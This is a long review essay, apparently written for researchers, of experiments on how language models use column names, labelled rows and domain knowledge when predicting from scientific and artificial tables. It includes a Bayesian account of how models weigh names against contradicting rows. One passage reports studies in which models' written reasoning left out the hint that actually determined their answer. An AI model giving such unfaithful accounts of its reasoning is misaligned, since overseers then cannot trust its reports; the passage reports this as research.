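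Shuffling gave every input column the name of another column in the same table and left the target's name unchanged. The prompt still showed what the table was about, but most of the gain disappeared. The remaining gain came almost entirely from the target's name. Shuffled names added 0.010 compared with a prompt that gave only the target's name, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero.

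This differs from TabLLM with no labelled rows, where shuffled names sometimes did much worse than placeholders and sometimes much better. Here the harm from altered names was close to zero on average, so content sensitivity and predictive utility are nearly equal when both prompts name the target. Five labelled rows may have kept the models from relying on names that clearly didn't fit.

Ma and colleagues attribute the step from correct names to rescaled values (0.109) to typical magnitudes, and the step from rescaled values to shuffled names (0.189) to attaching each name to the right column. This split is only rough, because rescaling also changed the target's scale and shuffling did not, and because shuffled names can mislead the model as well as deprive it of information.

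The gain from correct names vanished completely when the names came from a table in another field. For example, a table of soil measurements might get the names from a table of bicycle trips, including the name of the target. These prompts had the same layout as the prompts with correct names and were just as full of ordinary words, so familiar text alone doesn't explain why correct names help. Familiar text could still have helped a little if the wrong names did enough harm to cancel the benefit.

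### The target's name and instructions to use the names

The names in these experiments include the target's, which could in principle account for much of their effect. Ma and colleagues therefore tested the target's name and the column names separately, again with five labelled rows. The target's name alone raised the median R² by 0.063, and the column names alone raised it by 0.334. Adding the target's name to the column names raised it by only another 0.009, or 0.045 by the paired estimate.

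The target's name overlaps with information the other columns and the labelled rows already provide. If the columns are the dimensions of a beam and the strength of its concrete, an engineer can guess that the target is some kind of load or strength. The five labelled rows also show what values the target takes. The target's name still specifies the exact quantity, but this usually adds little.

Telling the models to pay attention to the names made hardly any difference, so they evidently use the names without a reminder. An instruction stating that each column name carries physical or domain-specific meaning raised the median R² by 0.014. Another, which also asked the models to consider causal relationships between the columns and the target, added less than 0.001. In the paired comparisons, both effects were below 0.001.

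Letting the models reason before answering didn't help either. With the correct names, extended reasoning raised R² in 49 of the 100 combinations of model and table, about what chance would give, and cost about seven times as much. Reasoning was limited to 2,000 tokens, however, and a higher limit might help more.

### Did the change of format cause the gain?

The prompt without names meets Sheem and colleagues' removal criterion but not their preservation criterion, because it also changes the format and seems to drop the units.

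Ma and colleagues also left missing values out of the prompt. In a list without column names, each omission shifts the position of every later number. For any rows with gaps, removing the names would therefore obscure which column each later number belongs to, as well as what the columns mean.

To deal with this, they built a standardised format in which both versions use the same codes for the columns and differ only in a short list of definitions. For an invented table about teeth, the prompts might contain:

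```
definitions without names   x1: input variable 1    x2: input variable 2
definitions with names      x1: tooth type          x2: sex
a labelled row in both      x1=v1_1; x2=v2_1; y=8.4
```

Both versions include the target's name and the units. Text values such as "male" also become codes, so they cannot reveal what a column is about. This comparison meets all three of Sheem and colleagues' criteria, so it is a proper measure of predictive utility.

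Column names raised the median R² from −0.006 to 0.299 in this format, a gain of 0.305. Ma and colleagues compare this with the gain of 0.334 in the original format, but neither of the prompts used for that figure named the target. A closer comparison is the gain in the original format when both prompts named the target, which works out to 0.280. With either comparison, the bare-list format does not account for the result.

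The size of the effect is less certain than the headline result suggests. Column names helped on 19 of the 20 tables, but the median gain was only about 0.11. Six tables gained more than 0.3, while seven gained less than 0.05 or lost slightly. Someone with one new table and five labelled rows should expect a gain nearer 0.1 than 0.3, though gains vary widely.

Models also use the meaning of the words in the cells. On the nine tables with text values, adding column names raised R² by 0.274, and replacing the codes in the cells with the original words raised it by a further 0.214. For two tables about 3D-printed parts, the words in the cells raised R² by about 0.48 and 0.49, compared with about 0.07 and 0.06 for column names.

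### Tables the models could not have seen

Six of the tables became available after the training cutoffs of all five models. If a developer had not documented a cutoff, Ma and colleagues used the model's release date, which made the latest cutoff 16 February 2026. Three contain laboratory measurements published in July 2026, and the other three contain bike and bus records from June 2026.

With 100 labelled rows, the language models scored between 0.761 and 0.902 on these six tables, and the three best conventional models scored between 0.828 and 0.851. Ma and colleagues conclude that memorisation alone does not explain the language models' performance. That seems right, but column names add very little at 100 rows, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gain from names depends on familiar data.

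Their results for individual tables come closer to answering that. In the standardised format with five labelled rows, median R² on the six new tables was:

| Table | Without column names | With column names | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike trips, Jersey City | −0.191 | 0.167 | +0.357 |
| Bike trips, Chicago | −0.099 | −0.088 | +0.011 |
| Bus ridership, New York | 0.127 | 0.301 | +0.173 |
| Hydrogen uptake in graphite | −0.281 | 0.087 | +0.368 |
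| Stiffness of 3D-printed parts | −0.195 | −0.161 | +0.034 |
| Hardness of 3D-printed parts | −0.265 | −0.217 | +0.048 |

Column names helped on all six new tables, though only slightly on three. The median gain was 0.11, the same as for the other 14 tables. If names helped mainly by letting the models match a table to a dataset from training, the gain should be clearly smaller on the new tables. However, six tables are too few to rule out a modest difference. The transport services have also published similar records for years, so the models may have learned about particular stations or routes during training. This concern doesn't apply to the laboratory tables.

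Most of the older tables were unlikely to be in the training data either. Eleven came from the researchers' own group or from collaborators and had never been public as datasets, although individual measurements may have appeared in earlier papers. The two dental tables came out in October 2025, after the documented training cutoffs of four of the models. Only one table, on the formation enthalpy of hydrocarbons, had been public for years. This suggests that the names mostly help the models use domain knowledge rather than recall the tables. The same researchers' formula tasks test this more directly.

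### Other models and other tasks

All these results come from tables with numerical targets, at most 30 input columns and at most 100 labelled rows. Newer models have superseded all five that were tested. Several more studies from 2026 cover other tasks, but mostly with small or older models and looser controls.

In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect on classification. They tested four older models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 Maverick, on six fairly recent datasets without giving them any labelled rows. Masking lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 20 percentage points on average. But they masked the class labels and the task description along with the column names, so the model had to choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1" with no information about what either meant.

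On a two-class task about glioma, a type of brain tumour, for example, three of the models fell from between 85% and 89% to between 33% and 35%. Guessing at random would get about half right if the classes were balanced. Scores this far below half suggest that the models could still separate the patients to some extent but attached the anonymous labels the wrong way round. Part of the 20-point drop is therefore unrelated to column names.

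By contrast, Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, tested small GPT-4.1 models on 18 familiar tables of business data and found that anonymising the column names had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing exact values with deciles (the lowest tenth, the next tenth and so on) removed the models' advantage, although a conventional model trained on the same deciles kept its accuracy. Ding nonetheless states in the abstract that the models depend on recognisable column names, a stronger claim than this result supports.

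The decile result fits Ma and colleagues' rescaling test, in which models also lost accuracy when numbers no longer had their real-world size. But some of Ding's tables are among the most widely copied in machine learning, so exact values could also help a model recall rows it has seen. Ding does not claim that this happened.

Column names can also help a language model choose which columns to use. In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) tested this with Qwen-7B, a small model, comparing selections of the same size. For numerical targets, average R² was 0.196 higher with the correct names than with anonymised names, and 0.161 higher than with shuffled ones. For classification, the differences in AUROC were only 0.016 and 0.008. R² and AUROC are not comparable, but the contrast suggests that results for numerical targets may not carry over to classification.

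Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had a more recent model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, write classification rules as short programs, which then made the predictions instead of the model. With 250 labelled rows, replacing the names of columns, datasets, classes and categories with meaningless identifiers raised the average error on eight public datasets from 22.7% to 23.8%. The increase of 1.1 percentage points (standard error 0.2) is small but well established, and the column names alone probably account for only part of it.

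## Experiments in which the names contradict the data

In an ordinary table, the column names and the labelled rows support the same prediction. An engineer who sees a column named "depth" in a table of beams would expect deeper beams to bend less, and the rows show that they do. If a language model predicts that a deep beam will bend little, it could have used the name, the rows or both. Removing the names shows how much worse the model does without them, but not which source it relies on when it has both. To find that out, researchers have to test the model on tables whose names contradict the rows.

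Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, kept the real column names but replaced the targets in the labelled rows with random numbers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 consistently did worse in this condition than in any other, and worse still when they were given more of these rows. The models were therefore learning from the targets in the prompt even when these conflicted with the names. But random targets have no relation to the other columns that a model could learn, so this experiment can't measure how much weight a model gives to the names relative to the rows.

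Ma and colleagues wrote 25 tasks in which the column names can contradict the data. Each uses a textbook formula in which two inputs play different roles, such as the length and radius of a wire in the formula for its electrical resistance. Ten of the formulas are power laws, and the rest are linear, exponential, square-root, logarithmic or rational.

### The beam task

A beam that rests on two supports sags when a load presses on its middle. The deflection is C / (width × depth³), where C depends on the load, the span and the material. If the width and the depth are equal, exchanging them changes nothing, so rows with equal values can't reveal which column is which. With C = 1:

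```
                  column 1   column 2   deflection
labelled row         1          1          1
labelled row         2          2          1/16
row to predict       1          2          ?

if column 1 is the width and column 2 the depth:   1 / (1 × 2³) = 1/8
if column 1 is the depth and column 2 the width:   1 / (2 × 1³) = 1/2
```

The two answers differ by a factor of four, and only the column names indicate which is right. The real prompts had five labelled rows, with dimensions from 100 to 200 mm, and each version of the task had its own undisclosed value of C. One prompt called the columns "cross-section width" and "cross-section depth in the bending direction", another swapped these names, and a third used neutral names such as "first geometric dimension". All three described the beam and the load, but none gave the formula. Half of the versions listed the columns in the opposite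 order, so any preference for the first column would cancel out.

Swapping the column names leaves the same words and numbers in the prompt. If the prediction changes, familiar text or a memorised dataset cannot easily explain it, so the change is much better evidence of domain knowledge than the result of a renaming test on a public table.

To score the answers, Ma and colleagues asked for a prediction for each row and for the same row with its two values exchanged. The relation score compares the ratio of the two predictions with the ratio that the formula gives under the correct names:

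```
relation score = log(prediction for (1, 2) / prediction for (2, 1))
                 ÷ log(formula for (1, 2) / formula for (2, 1))
```

For the beam, the formula gives 1/8 and 1/2, a ratio of 1/4.

| Prediction for (1, 2) | Prediction for (2, 1) | Ratio | Relation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | +1 (follows the correct names) |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 (no preference) |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 4 | −1 (follows the swapped names) |

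Scores can fall outside this range if a model exaggerates the difference. On a task about how high a ball rises against air resistance, the median score was +1.65.

With the correct names, the median score ranged from 0.61 for rational formulas to 0.98 for power laws. With neutral names, it was 0 for every type of formula. With swapped names, the median was negative on all 25 tasks. In 92.1% of 2,500 paired evaluations, the score was higher with the correct names than with the swapped ones, and in 68.6% the swap changed it from positive to negative. In the other evaluations where the correct names scored higher, the swap moved the predictions in the expected direction without fully reversing them.

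The relation score ignores the overall size of the predictions, because two answers that are both ten times too large still have the right ratio. Ma and colleagues therefore also compared the predicted values with the formula. Of the 29,941 valid predictions with correct or swapped names, 79% were closer to the value implied by the names in the prompt than to the value implied by the opposite assignment. A typical prediction by Gemini 3 Flash was within 0.7% of the value the names implied, which suggests the model could apply the formula almost exactly without seeing it. DeepSeek-V3.2 was typically off by 56%.

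These prompts made the formulas easier to recognise than most tables would, because they described the physical situation in full sentences and used unusually explicit column names. The results therefore show that models can use names in this way, but not how often they do so when the header is terse.

### Labelled rows that follow the wrong relation

For 12 of the tasks, Ma and colleagues then replaced some of the five labelled rows with rows that contradicted the names. In the beam task, a row with width 1 and depth 2 would have a deflection of 1/2 instead of 1/8. These are some of the median relation scores for the five models together:

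| Contradicting rows out of five | Neutral names | Correct names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | +0.89 |
| 1 | 0.00 | +0.56 |
| 2 | −0.11 | +0.37 |
| 4 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.86 | −0.24 |

When the column names were neutral, the models mostly followed the rows. When the names were informative, five contradicting rows moved the score only as far as about 2.4 such rows did with neutral names. Five rows that supported the original relation moved the score to +0.86 with neutral names, so the models had no built-in preference for the swapped relation.

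Prior weight expresses the difference between the two columns as a single number:

```
prior weight = (score with names − score without) / (1 − score without)

five contradicting rows:   (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86) = 0.33
```

A prior weight of 0 means the names made no difference, and 1 means the model followed the names completely and ignored the rows. Averaged over one to five contradicting rows, the prior weight was 0.43 for the five models together. It was 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-5.2, 0.29 for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

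The prior weight also varied widely between tasks, from 0.17 to 1.00. It was highest for the shear strength of soil, which is the soil's cohesion plus a fraction of the pressure on it. In that task, the median score stayed at +1.00 even when all five rows contradicted the names. It isn't clear why the models followed the names so much more closely for soil than for beams, where the prior weight was 0.29.

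### The Bayesian account

Ma and colleagues think the models combine names and rows roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Under this rule, a reasoner starts with odds for one hypothesis against another, and each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by a factor that depends on how much better one hypothesis explains it. Their simulated reasoner, which they call a Bayesian observer, considers only the original relation and the swapped one. If each contradicting row divides the odds of the original relation by r, then after k such rows:

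```
odds of the original relation   =  starting odds / r^k
probability of that relation, p =  odds / (1 + odds)
predicted relation score        =  2p − 1
```

The last line assumes that the prediction is an average of the two relations on a logarithmic scale, weighted by their probabilities. With neutral names, the starting odds are even. Treating the names as a prior means assuming that informative names can change these odds but not r.

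For Gemini 3 Flash, the fitted observer had a median starting probability of 0.92, or odds of 11.5 to 1, and each contradicting row divided the odds by about 1.52. Those two numbers give the following:

| Contradicting rows | Score with names | Score without | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.84 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| 5 | +0.17 | −0.78 | 0.54 |
| 10 | −0.70 | −0.97 | 0.14 |
| 20 | −0.99 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

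To test the account, Ma and colleagues reran the tasks with 20 labelled rows, of which between 0 and 20 contradicted the names. They fitted the starting odds and r for each model and task using only the prompts with up to five contradicting rows. They then predicted the scores for prompts with 8, 12, 16 and 20 contradicting rows.

For every model except DeepSeek-V3.2, the average scores with names came within 0.10 of the observer's prediction, and the differences were compatible with zero. The predicted and observed prior weights also correlated at 0.87 or more, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are only four points per model and both weights fall as contradictions accumulate. The observer predicted individual tasks rather poorly, with a root-mean-squared error between 0.26 and 0.58 on a scale from −1 to +1. On the soil task, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the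 names no matter how many of the 20 rows contradicted them.

The account failed for DeepSeek-V3.2. Its scores with names averaged 0.40 below the prediction, and its observed prior weights moved in the opposite direction to the predicted ones (a correlation of −0.80). For the observer, a contradicting row has the same effect with or without names, but for DeepSeek the fitted effect (log r) was 2.2 times as strong with names. A separate goodness-of-fit test on all the data did not reject the observer even for DeepSeek, so that test is evidently not very sensitive.

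Even where the observer fits, the models do not use the evidence well. The labelled rows came from exact formulas, so a single contradicting row rules out the original relation. In the beam example, the rows with equal dimensions fix C at 1, so a deflection of 1/2 for width 1 and depth 2 fits only the swapped names. Yet the models' fitted values of r were only between 1.07 and 1.58. Such weak updating would make more sense with real measurements, which contain errors, and the models may have learned it from them. "Consistent with Bayesian updating" describes only the shape of the curve here, because the strength of the evidence was fitted to each model and task.

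Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a simpler setting. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, they showed language models sequences of flips from biased coins, and the models' predictions broadly followed Bayes' rule. Deviations came mainly from a poor starting belief. Neither experiment shows that a model represents two hypotheses and computes their odds. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that although a trained model can approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, this doesn't establish how it acquired an understanding of what the task is about. Ma and colleagues likewise call their evidence behavioural and say that confirming the account would require studying the models' internal workings.

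The declining weight of a prior doesn't explain the finding by Jang and colleagues that examples can displace scientific knowledge. Examples that agree with a formula should make a Bayesian reasoner more confident in it. But when GPT-5.2 received ten such examples, the share of answers it derived purely from a formula fell by about 20 percentage points in both economics and geoscience. Accuracy dropped from 88.3% to 72.7% in economics, where the formula had been working, and rose from 55.3% to 68.7% in geoscience, where the model had often misapplied it.

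### When a strong prior helps

Relying on column names helps when the labelled rows don't settle the answer. In the 20-row experiment with no contradicting rows, Gemini 3 Flash's total error was 17% of the sum of the true targets, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the names contradict correct rows, relying on them makes a model slower to correct its predictions. This delay matters most with few rows, since the prior weight fell towards zero as the number of contradicting rows approached 20.

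Ma and colleagues suggest that models with a smaller prior weight may suit research in which new observations are likely to depart from established knowledge. Their own data give some reason to doubt this, because the models with the strongest priors (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2) also responded most to each contradicting row under neutral names. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded least, with an r of 1.07, so its low prior weight reflects little use of the names in these tasks rather than a greater ability to learn from rows. The pattern also doesn't fully hold on real tables, where DeepSeek gained slightly more from names than Qwen3.5-397B did.

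Busch, Tacke and colleagues found a similar trade-off in predictions about molecules (*In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, 2026). Their models received each molecule as a string of text and predicted a property such as solubility. With 60 labelled molecules, the models did worse than with none in 19 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, and most recovered with 1,000. Busch and colleagues attribute the dip to a conflict between prior knowledge and too few examples.

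They also disguised the task by hiding the property's name, replacing the symbols in the strings and rescaling the target. This raised the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's predicted energies and the true ones from about 0.06 to 0.44. But the original energies were large negative numbers that several models handled badly, so the rescaling may account for part of that gain. For another property, lipophilicity, the full disguise lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation from about 0.72 to 0.35.

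Newer models still recover familiar relations more readily than altered ones. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulations that followed a modified version of a published law. The models chose which measurements to take and then proposed a formula. When all fourteen could recite the published law beforehand, they recovered its basic form in 92% of attempts but the complete modified law in only 12% to 13%. GPT-6 did best, with 42% across all problems.

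The low figure may reflect how hard the added terms are to detect rather than the models' prior knowledge, since the complete modified law was just as hard to find when no model could recite the original. Ma and colleagues' design avoids this problem because the swapped relation is exactly as complex as the original.

It is also unclear whether models generally rely too much on what they already know. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed selected facts in database tables and asked models questions about them. Stronger models were more accurate but still didn't reliably answer from the altered table. In contrast, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models choosing successive experiments inferred more from new results than a rational agent would. How much models rely on prior knowledge rather than new data probably depends on the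 task as well as the model.

### What the models write before they answer

In the formula tasks, Ma and colleagues inferred domain knowledge from the models' predictions. They also looked for it in the models' written reasoning, again using their 20 real tables with five labelled rows. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B return their reasoning in full, so the detailed analysis covers those two.

They restored the names in steps, first the target's, then 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the other column names. They deleted from each piece of reasoning every word that appeared in the prompt or the table, so that copying "shear force" from a header would not count as knowledge. Then they counted the remaining terms characteristic of the table's field, and trained a classifier to guess from the remaining text which of nine fields the table belonged to.

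| Names in the prompt | Field terms, DeepSeek | Field terms, Qwen | Probability of correct field, DeepSeek | Probability of correct field, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Target only | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Target and half of the columns | 8.7 | 9.0 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| All | 13.2 | 17.2 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Giving the models all the column names instead of none also improved their predictions. R² rose on 17 of the 20 tables for each model, by a median of 0.25 for DeepSeek and 0.17 for Qwen.

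However, field vocabulary and accuracy don't rise at the same rate. Restoring the target's name alone raised Qwen's probability of the correct field about halfway to its final value. In the separate test without written reasoning, the same name accounted for less than a fifth of Qwen's total gain in R². A model can evidently write about the right subject without predicting much better. With all the names restored, DeepSeek used 13 field terms per answer, yet its prior weight on the formula tasks was only 0.04.

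Written reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often followed a hint in the prompt that their written reasoning left out, and others in which they kept writing long after their answer was fixed. Garnelo and Czarnecki found cases in tabular prediction where a model's predictions largely matched the data but the rule it gave did not. The main experiments on the real tables and all the formula tasks ran with reasoning switched off, so those predictions have no written reasoning to examine.

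Jang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by examining the probabilities a model assigned to possible answers. Adding examples shifted probability from the formula's answer to the answer that fit the examples, which matches the change in the written reasoning. The swapped names in the formula tasks are stronger evidence in one respect, because the experimenters changed the names directly and the predictions changed with them.

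## How well language models predict from numbers alone

Without column names, a language model has to find patterns in the numbers alone, as gradient-boosted trees and TabPFN do. In some published experiments, language models do this almost as well as the best conventional models, but in others they do far worse than decades-old methods.

### Early tests on artificial data

Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on data that had no subject at all. They filled *d* columns, named X1 to X*d*, with random numbers, drew a hidden weight for each column, and set the class by the sign of the weighted sum:

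```
class = 1 if z₁·X1 + z₂·X2 + … + z_d·Xd ≥ 0, otherwise 0
```

With two columns and 20 labelled rows, the language models did about as well as logistic regression, which estimates the weights and so suits this task well, and the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the class of the most similar labelled row. Adding columns makes the task harder for any method, because the same 20 rows have to determine more weights, but the language models got worse faster than the other two methods.

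Extra rows helped GPT-4 but hardly improved GPT-3.5. With eight columns and 200 labelled rows, GPT-4 matched the nearest-neighbour method but still trailed logistic regression. Bordt and colleagues concluded that much of the models' success on new real-world tables came from knowledge of the world.

Other early results were more favourable. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that a large enough version of Codex, an OpenAI model for code, could do a similar task with 16 columns of whole numbers and 16 labelled rows per class. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 could rival linear regression and gradient boosting at predicting numbers.

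Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) also used numerical targets in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They generated functions of one to four inputs from a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. They then showed Qwen-3 models up to 49 labelled points from each function. The Qwen-3 models' errors were generally close to those of a Gaussian-process regression that used the correct settings, and were no larger with four inputs than with one, though a table with four inputs is still narrow.

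### Five explanations for poor predictions

Garnelo and Czarnecki tried to find out why language models do badly on tables. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the labelled and unlabelled rows as CSV files and asked for all the predictions in one answer. The model could not run code, so it could not train a conventional model, and the experiment therefore measures what it can do by itself.

They started with 19 small datasets. They dropped four that Claude seemed to have memorised and four on which no conventional model beat the majority class. On the remaining 11, two of them artificial, Claude's average score was 0.42, where 0 is the majority-class baseline and 1 is the best conventional model. They then tested five possible explanations:

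| Possible explanation | Test | Result for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from the other until they separate | Small improvement, to about 0.4, while the conventional models succeeded |
| The CSV format hides the columns | Add the target itself as an extra column | Found and copied it almost perfectly, even in the widest table, with 60 columns |
| Numbers have too many digits | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No change |
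| One answer has to contain too many predictions | Ask for a half or a quarter of the test rows at a time | 0.422 with all rows, 0.412 with half, 0.407 with a quarter |
| The table has too many columns | Change the number of columns by random projection | Score fell as columns were added |

Garnelo and Czarnecki reject the first four explanations and accept the last. The copying test shows that Claude can find a column in a wide table, but copying one column doesn't require combining several. The result for separated classes also fits their conclusion. Two classes can separate completely along a direction that combines all the columns and still overlap in each column on its own, so the model would have to combine columns to tell them apart.

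### Random projection

A random projection replaces the columns of a table with random mixtures of them. Each new column is a weighted sum of all the old ones, with randomly drawn weights that stay the same for every row. For the invented heart patient from earlier, two new columns might be:

```
original row    age = 58, blood_pressure = 132, cholesterol = 219

new column 0    0.3 × 58 + 0.8 × 132 + 0.5 × 219 = 232.5
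new column 1    0.9 × 58 + 0.1 × 132 + 0.4 × 219 = 153.0
```

The experimenter can choose how many new columns to make. This changes the width of the table while keeping much of its information, although some is lost when there are very few columns. The new columns have no meaningful names, because medicine has no term for a sum such as 0.3 × age + 0.8 × blood pressure + 0.5 × cholesterol. A model therefore can't use background knowledge of the subject, even if it can identify the table's source.

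Garnelo and Czarnecki projected each of the 11 datasets to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to its original number of columns. Claude's score fell by an average of 0.009 per added column, or about 0.27 for 30 columns. With 16 or more columns, its score was at or below the majority-class baseline on most datasets. The eight conventional models stayed level or improved, gaining between 0.000 and 0.012 per added column, because more projected columns preserve more of the original information.

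Claude's score tended to fall as the number of columns rose, but the correlation was weak (−0.21), so the number of columns accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the scores. Much of the rest presumably comes from other differences between the datasets.

In a second, cleaner version of the experiment, Garnelo and Czarnecki took 20 artificial datasets with only two columns, such as spirals and checkerboards, and expanded them to between 4 and 64 columns by the same kind of mixing. (With the 11 datasets above, these seem to make up the 31 in their abstract.) Any two of the new columns normally contain all the information in the original two, in a stretched and skewed form, so a model could ignore the rest and lose little. Claude's score still fell rapidly as columns were added, so the additional columns must have interfered with its predictions.

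Claude never saw a column name in any of these experiments. According to the appendix, the header of each CSV file contained only the integers 0, 1, 2 and so on, even when the table had its original columns. The classes were integers too, and the instructions didn't mention the subject. The loss of names therefore cannot explain why Claude did worse on wider tables. The title, *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, is also too broad, because the experiments show only that one model predicts badly from wide tables of anonymous numbers. They didn't test it on the same tables with their column names.

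Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which builds a tabular model called Nexus, and both authors wrote the white paper on it. They advise practitioners to use purpose-built tabular models and cite that paper, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But they print the full prompt and the code for the artificial datasets, which makes the work fairly easy to check.

### What the predictions resemble

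On data with two columns, Claude's predictions resembled those of a method that relies on nearby points. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 60 labelled points from each of the 20 artificial datasets, asked it to classify a grid of 400 others, and compared its answers with those of 252 versions of conventional models. A Gaussian process that gave most weight to close neighbours matched best, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of the grid. The nearest-neighbour method agreed on 91.0%. A Qwen model also behaved most like distance-based methods.

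Akata and colleagues found something similar for numerical targets. Their models' predictions best fit functions that vary over short distances, even after a correction for the fact that rougher functions make almost any prediction look more likely.

On the 11 wider datasets, no conventional model agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki also replaced some of each conventional model's predictions with the majority class, more often for wider tables, but this raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points. This suggests that Claude isn't simply using a conventional method and guessing the majority class more often as tables get wider.

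The change is probably smaller than the drop from 91.6% to 64.8% suggests. For the grids, Garnelo and Czarnecki took a majority vote over ten runs, which removes much of the randomness in a language model's answers. For the wider datasets they used single answers, and some of these datasets have six or eight classes, which makes disagreement more likely.

Having only two columns doesn't guarantee good predictions either. In a separate test, Claude received 160 labelled points from each artificial dataset and had to classify 40 new points and explain the rule behind the labels. In 10 of the 20 tasks, neither its predictions nor its explanation matched the real pattern.

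### Why scientific tables give a different picture

Ma and colleagues found no such failure. On their 20 scientific tables, with column names and 100 labelled rows, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a median R² of 0.907 and TabPFN reached 0.908. In a paired comparison the difference was 0.0006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.012. Opus 4.5 is the immediate predecessor of the model that Garnelo and Czarnecki tested, so a decline in ability between versions is an unlikely explanation. The experiments differ in several other ways:

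| | Garnelo and Czarnecki | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A class | A number |
| Columns | 4 to 60 originally, 1 to 64 after mixing | 4 to 30 |
| Labelled rows | 120 to 552 on the 11 datasets | 0 to 100 |
| Predictions per request | 30 to 138 on the 11 datasets | 1 |
| Column names | Never | With and without |

Column names explain little of the gap. Without them, Opus 4.5 still scored 0.881 with 100 labelled rows, compared with 0.865 for carefully tuned gradient-boosted trees. The prompts still included the text values in nine of the tables and kept the numbers on their natural scale, which may have helped somewhat. With five labelled rows and no names, hiding that scale lowered R² by about 0.04. But 11 of the tables contain only numbers, so these clues are unlikely to account for the whole result.

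**The number of columns** can't be the whole explanation either. Three of the scientific tables have 30 columns whose names carry little meaning, and if language models failed on every wide table, they would have failed on these. Given the column names and 100 labelled rows, the five language models together differed from the three best conventional models by +0.013 and −0.012 on the two drug-solubility tables, and by −0.065 on the table of formation enthalpies.

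The drug tables are a weak test, though, because the same compounds appear in both the labelled rows and the test rows, so a model could do well by finding the matching compound and adjusting its value. The language models had their largest deficit of all 20 tables on the enthalpy table, which would fit extra columns making their predictions moderately worse. But they had their largest lead on the table of building emissions, which has 14 columns.

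How information is spread across the columns may matter more than the number of columns. In a real table, a few columns often contain most of the useful information, and a model can do well by finding them. In the task by Bordt and colleagues, every column contributes to the answer, and a random projection spreads the information over all the new columns. Claude's average of 0.42 on the original datasets is weak evidence for this explanation. Six of the 11 datasets have at least 22 columns, and with that many mixed columns Claude usually did no better than predicting the majority class. However, the narrower datasets could also have raised the average.

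Additional labelled rows helped conventional models more than language models in Garnelo and Czarnecki's experiments. When the number of rows increased from 50 to 100, median R² on the scientific tables rose by 0.083 for TabPFN and by 0.016 for language models given column names. With several hundred rows, the conventional models would probably have outperformed the language models on these tables too. The number of rows could explain why Claude scored below conventional models, but not why its score fell to that of always predicting the majority class.

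Numerical targets may suit language models better than classes. A numerical label shows how large the target is, while a class label only shows which side of a boundary the row is on. The scoring also differs. Under R², predicting 9.1 mm for a tooth that measures 9.4 mm is nearly as good as a perfect prediction, whereas a prediction just on the wrong side of a class boundary counts as wrong. The good results from Akata and colleagues and *From Words to Numbers* were also for numerical targets. But Codex managed a classification task with 16 columns, so classifying from many numbers isn't impossible for a language model.

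The effect of the number of predictions per request has been only partly tested. Garnelo and Czarnecki found no benefit from smaller batches, but their smallest batches still contained roughly 7 to 35 rows, whereas Ma and colleagues asked for one row at a time. Single-row requests might work better because the model can use all its computation for one prediction. There is some evidence against this. Claude could copy the right answer for every row in a long list, so it wasn't losing track of the rows, and Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions got worse with more columns even though they asked about one row at a time.

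The most likely explanation is that Garnelo and Czarnecki's tasks combined two difficulties that the scientific tables mostly lacked: class targets and information spread over many columns. Neither study varied the type of target or tried both single-row and batch requests. A researcher could test this explanation directly on Ma and colleagues' tables by splitting each numerical target at its median into "high" and "low" and asking the same model for the class instead of the number. The researcher could then repeat both versions with randomly mixed columns and with many rows per request.

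## Models trained on tables, tested without their column names

Claude, GPT and the other prompted models learned mainly from ordinary text. Several research groups have instead trained models on hundreds or millions of tables, most with real column names. This training gives a model much more practice at combining names with values, but it may also make the model more dependent on the names.

These models take in names in different ways. Here is roughly how five of them would represent an age of 58 in an invented table of heart patients:

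```
TabuLa-8B                "The age is 58."
ConTextTab               vector for 58 + vector for "age"
Relational Transformer   vector for 58 + vector for "age of patient"
TabSTAR                  text "age: 50–60 (Quantile 60–70%)", merged with the number 0.4
Schema-1                 name, value, summary of the column and missing-value pattern
```

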